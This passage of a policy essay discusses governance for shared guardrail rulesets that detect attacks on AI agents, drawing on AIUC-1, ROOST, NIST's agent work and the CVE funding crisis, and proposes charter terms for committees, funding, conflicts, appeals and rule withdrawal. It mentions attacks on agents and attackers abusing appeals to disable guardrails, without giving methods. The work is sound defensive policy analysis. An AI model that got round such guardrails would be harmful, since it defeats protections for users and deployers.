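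The AIUC-1 standard could let buyers check that a deployer has written its permission rules and tests them. Joshi and colleagues match the standard's requirements to rules that restrict tool calls, limit access to data, send risky actions to a person and log what the agent did. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also works on insurance for agents. An insurer loses money when an agent causes damage, so it has good reason to demand strong controls. It has less reason to care about a toolmaker that loses sales when a guardrail wrongly blocks its tool, so a certificate should also cover false positives and appeals.

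ROOST comes closest to being a host for conduct rules, since it already hosts OpenAI's policies for teenagers. It has also started a community for people who use open models to protect online spaces. But it argued for the model on the grounds that organisations should set their own policies, so it might be reluctant to set a minimum for everybody. It could instead publish competing policies, with the arguments for each and a record of who supports it.

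The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the widest programme, though none of its work so far produces rules that a guardrail could load. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the aim is agents that people can adopt with confidence and that work together smoothly. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

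The results so far are mostly advice and vocabulary. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on identifying agents and authorising their actions. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. A shared vocabulary would help show whether two rulesets cover the same attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people about AI incidents and lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

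It would be difficult for NIST to host international conduct rules. The centre that runs the initiative was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gave it the task of protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A European regulator could use the centre's list of attacks without much worry, but would probably not let the centre decide what an agent may say to European teenagers.

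### What happened to the CVE catalogue

A shared ruleset also needs steady funding, and relying on one source can put that at risk, as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme shows. CVE gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that vendors, customers and rule authors know they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with money from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

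On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that this funding would run out the next day. Security teams around the world were alarmed, and CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract's value at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to March 2026. CISA didn't answer questions about what would happen after that.

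People had started to build alternatives within hours. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organisations were forming to replace the system. One was the CVE Foundation, which members of the programme's own board announced. Alternatives protect against the loss of a funder, but two catalogues could give the same flaw different numbers, which would defeat the purpose of CVE. Rival sets of attack rules would do less harm because an engine can run both, although customers might get more false positives.

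CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract before the second deadline and removed the expiry date. Its sources thought the programme now had a protected line in CISA's budget. According to minutes it quotes, the board had heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". The funding was now more secure, but it still came from one government.

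Congress then considered giving the arrangement a legal basis. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a planned addition to the 2027 defence bill. Two months later, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported officials' warnings that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable. Both concerns are reasonable, and a law could protect a programme's budget and independence while leaving its technical methods to the people who run it.

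Secure funding didn't settle arguments about quality either. In September, CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era" as the number of catalogued flaws surged. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan didn't deal with software identifiers and CISA had not released its baseline measurements. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether the catalogue is improving.

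The case for a single large funder is still stronger than the scare makes it look. CVE has operated for more than 26 years, while ATR's appeal for sponsors attracted one contributor. But a funding interruption could hurt an attack ruleset sooner than it would CVE. Old CVE numbers stay valid even if no new ones appear, whereas some of the attacks that Teuwen and colleagues studied triggered only brand-new rules.

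### Terms for a charter

A charter for shared attack rules could deal with many of these problems before they arise.

ATR's plan for a nine-seat committee is a useful starting point. Three seats could go to guardrail vendors and model developers, two to deployers, two to companies whose tools the rules might flag, and two to independent researchers and testers. The vendors and developers would then need at least two other votes for a majority. Some companies fit several groups (Microsoft develops models, sells guardrails and runs agents), so the charter should limit each company and its subsidiaries to one seat in total.

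Minimum conduct rules need a different committee, because knowing how to detect insults doesn't give someone a better right to decide which ones to forbid. Users, deployers and groups the rules are likely to affect should vote on the rules, while engineers advise on whether a guardrail can apply them consistently. The committee should publish its reasons and any dissent, since members can understand the evidence and still disagree.

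A charter could limit each funder to a quarter of the budget and require a reserve that covers a year's costs. Lin estimated that $8,000 a month would pay for a second ATR maintainer, so a year's reserve would be $96,000. If four sponsors each paid $2,000 a month and one left, the reserve could replace that sponsor's share for four years. The cap would be harmful at the start, when a project may have only one willing sponsor, so it should apply only after two or three years. An open licence also matters because it lets someone else continue the rules if the organisation fails.

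**Conflicts of interest.** Anyone who works for, or takes money from, a competitor of the company a rule would flag should be able to submit evidence but not vote. The same restriction should apply to sponsors, including a company that has paid for help with its own rules. Enforcing this strictly could leave nobody to approve an urgent rule, since so many specialists work for competing vendors. Two maintainers without a conflict could therefore publish an emergency rule that would expire after 14 days unless the committee confirmed it.

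The charter has to specify how guardrails apply a rule while it is under appeal. If the evidence shows that a tool steals passwords, they should keep blocking it. If the dispute is about whether the tool's advertising is too aggressive, they should only raise an alert until the reviewer decides. An appeal should never suspend a rule automatically, and appellants should have to identify themselves, because attackers could otherwise use appeals to switch off protection. From its first year, the organisation should publish how many appeals it receives, how long they take and how many succeed, so that outsiders have the baseline that CVE's critics wanted.

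**Withdrawing rules.** ROOST presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. Permanence is reassuring for people who build on a model, but it would be unfair to a company that a faulty rule labels malicious. When the committee withdraws a rule, it should send a signed notice with the reason, and engines should stop enforcing the rule within a day, even where a customer has pinned an older ruleset. The organisation should keep the text so that investigators can reproduce old verdicts. A deployer with a good reason to keep using the rule could copy it into its own policy, under its own name, and would have to answer any complaints about it.
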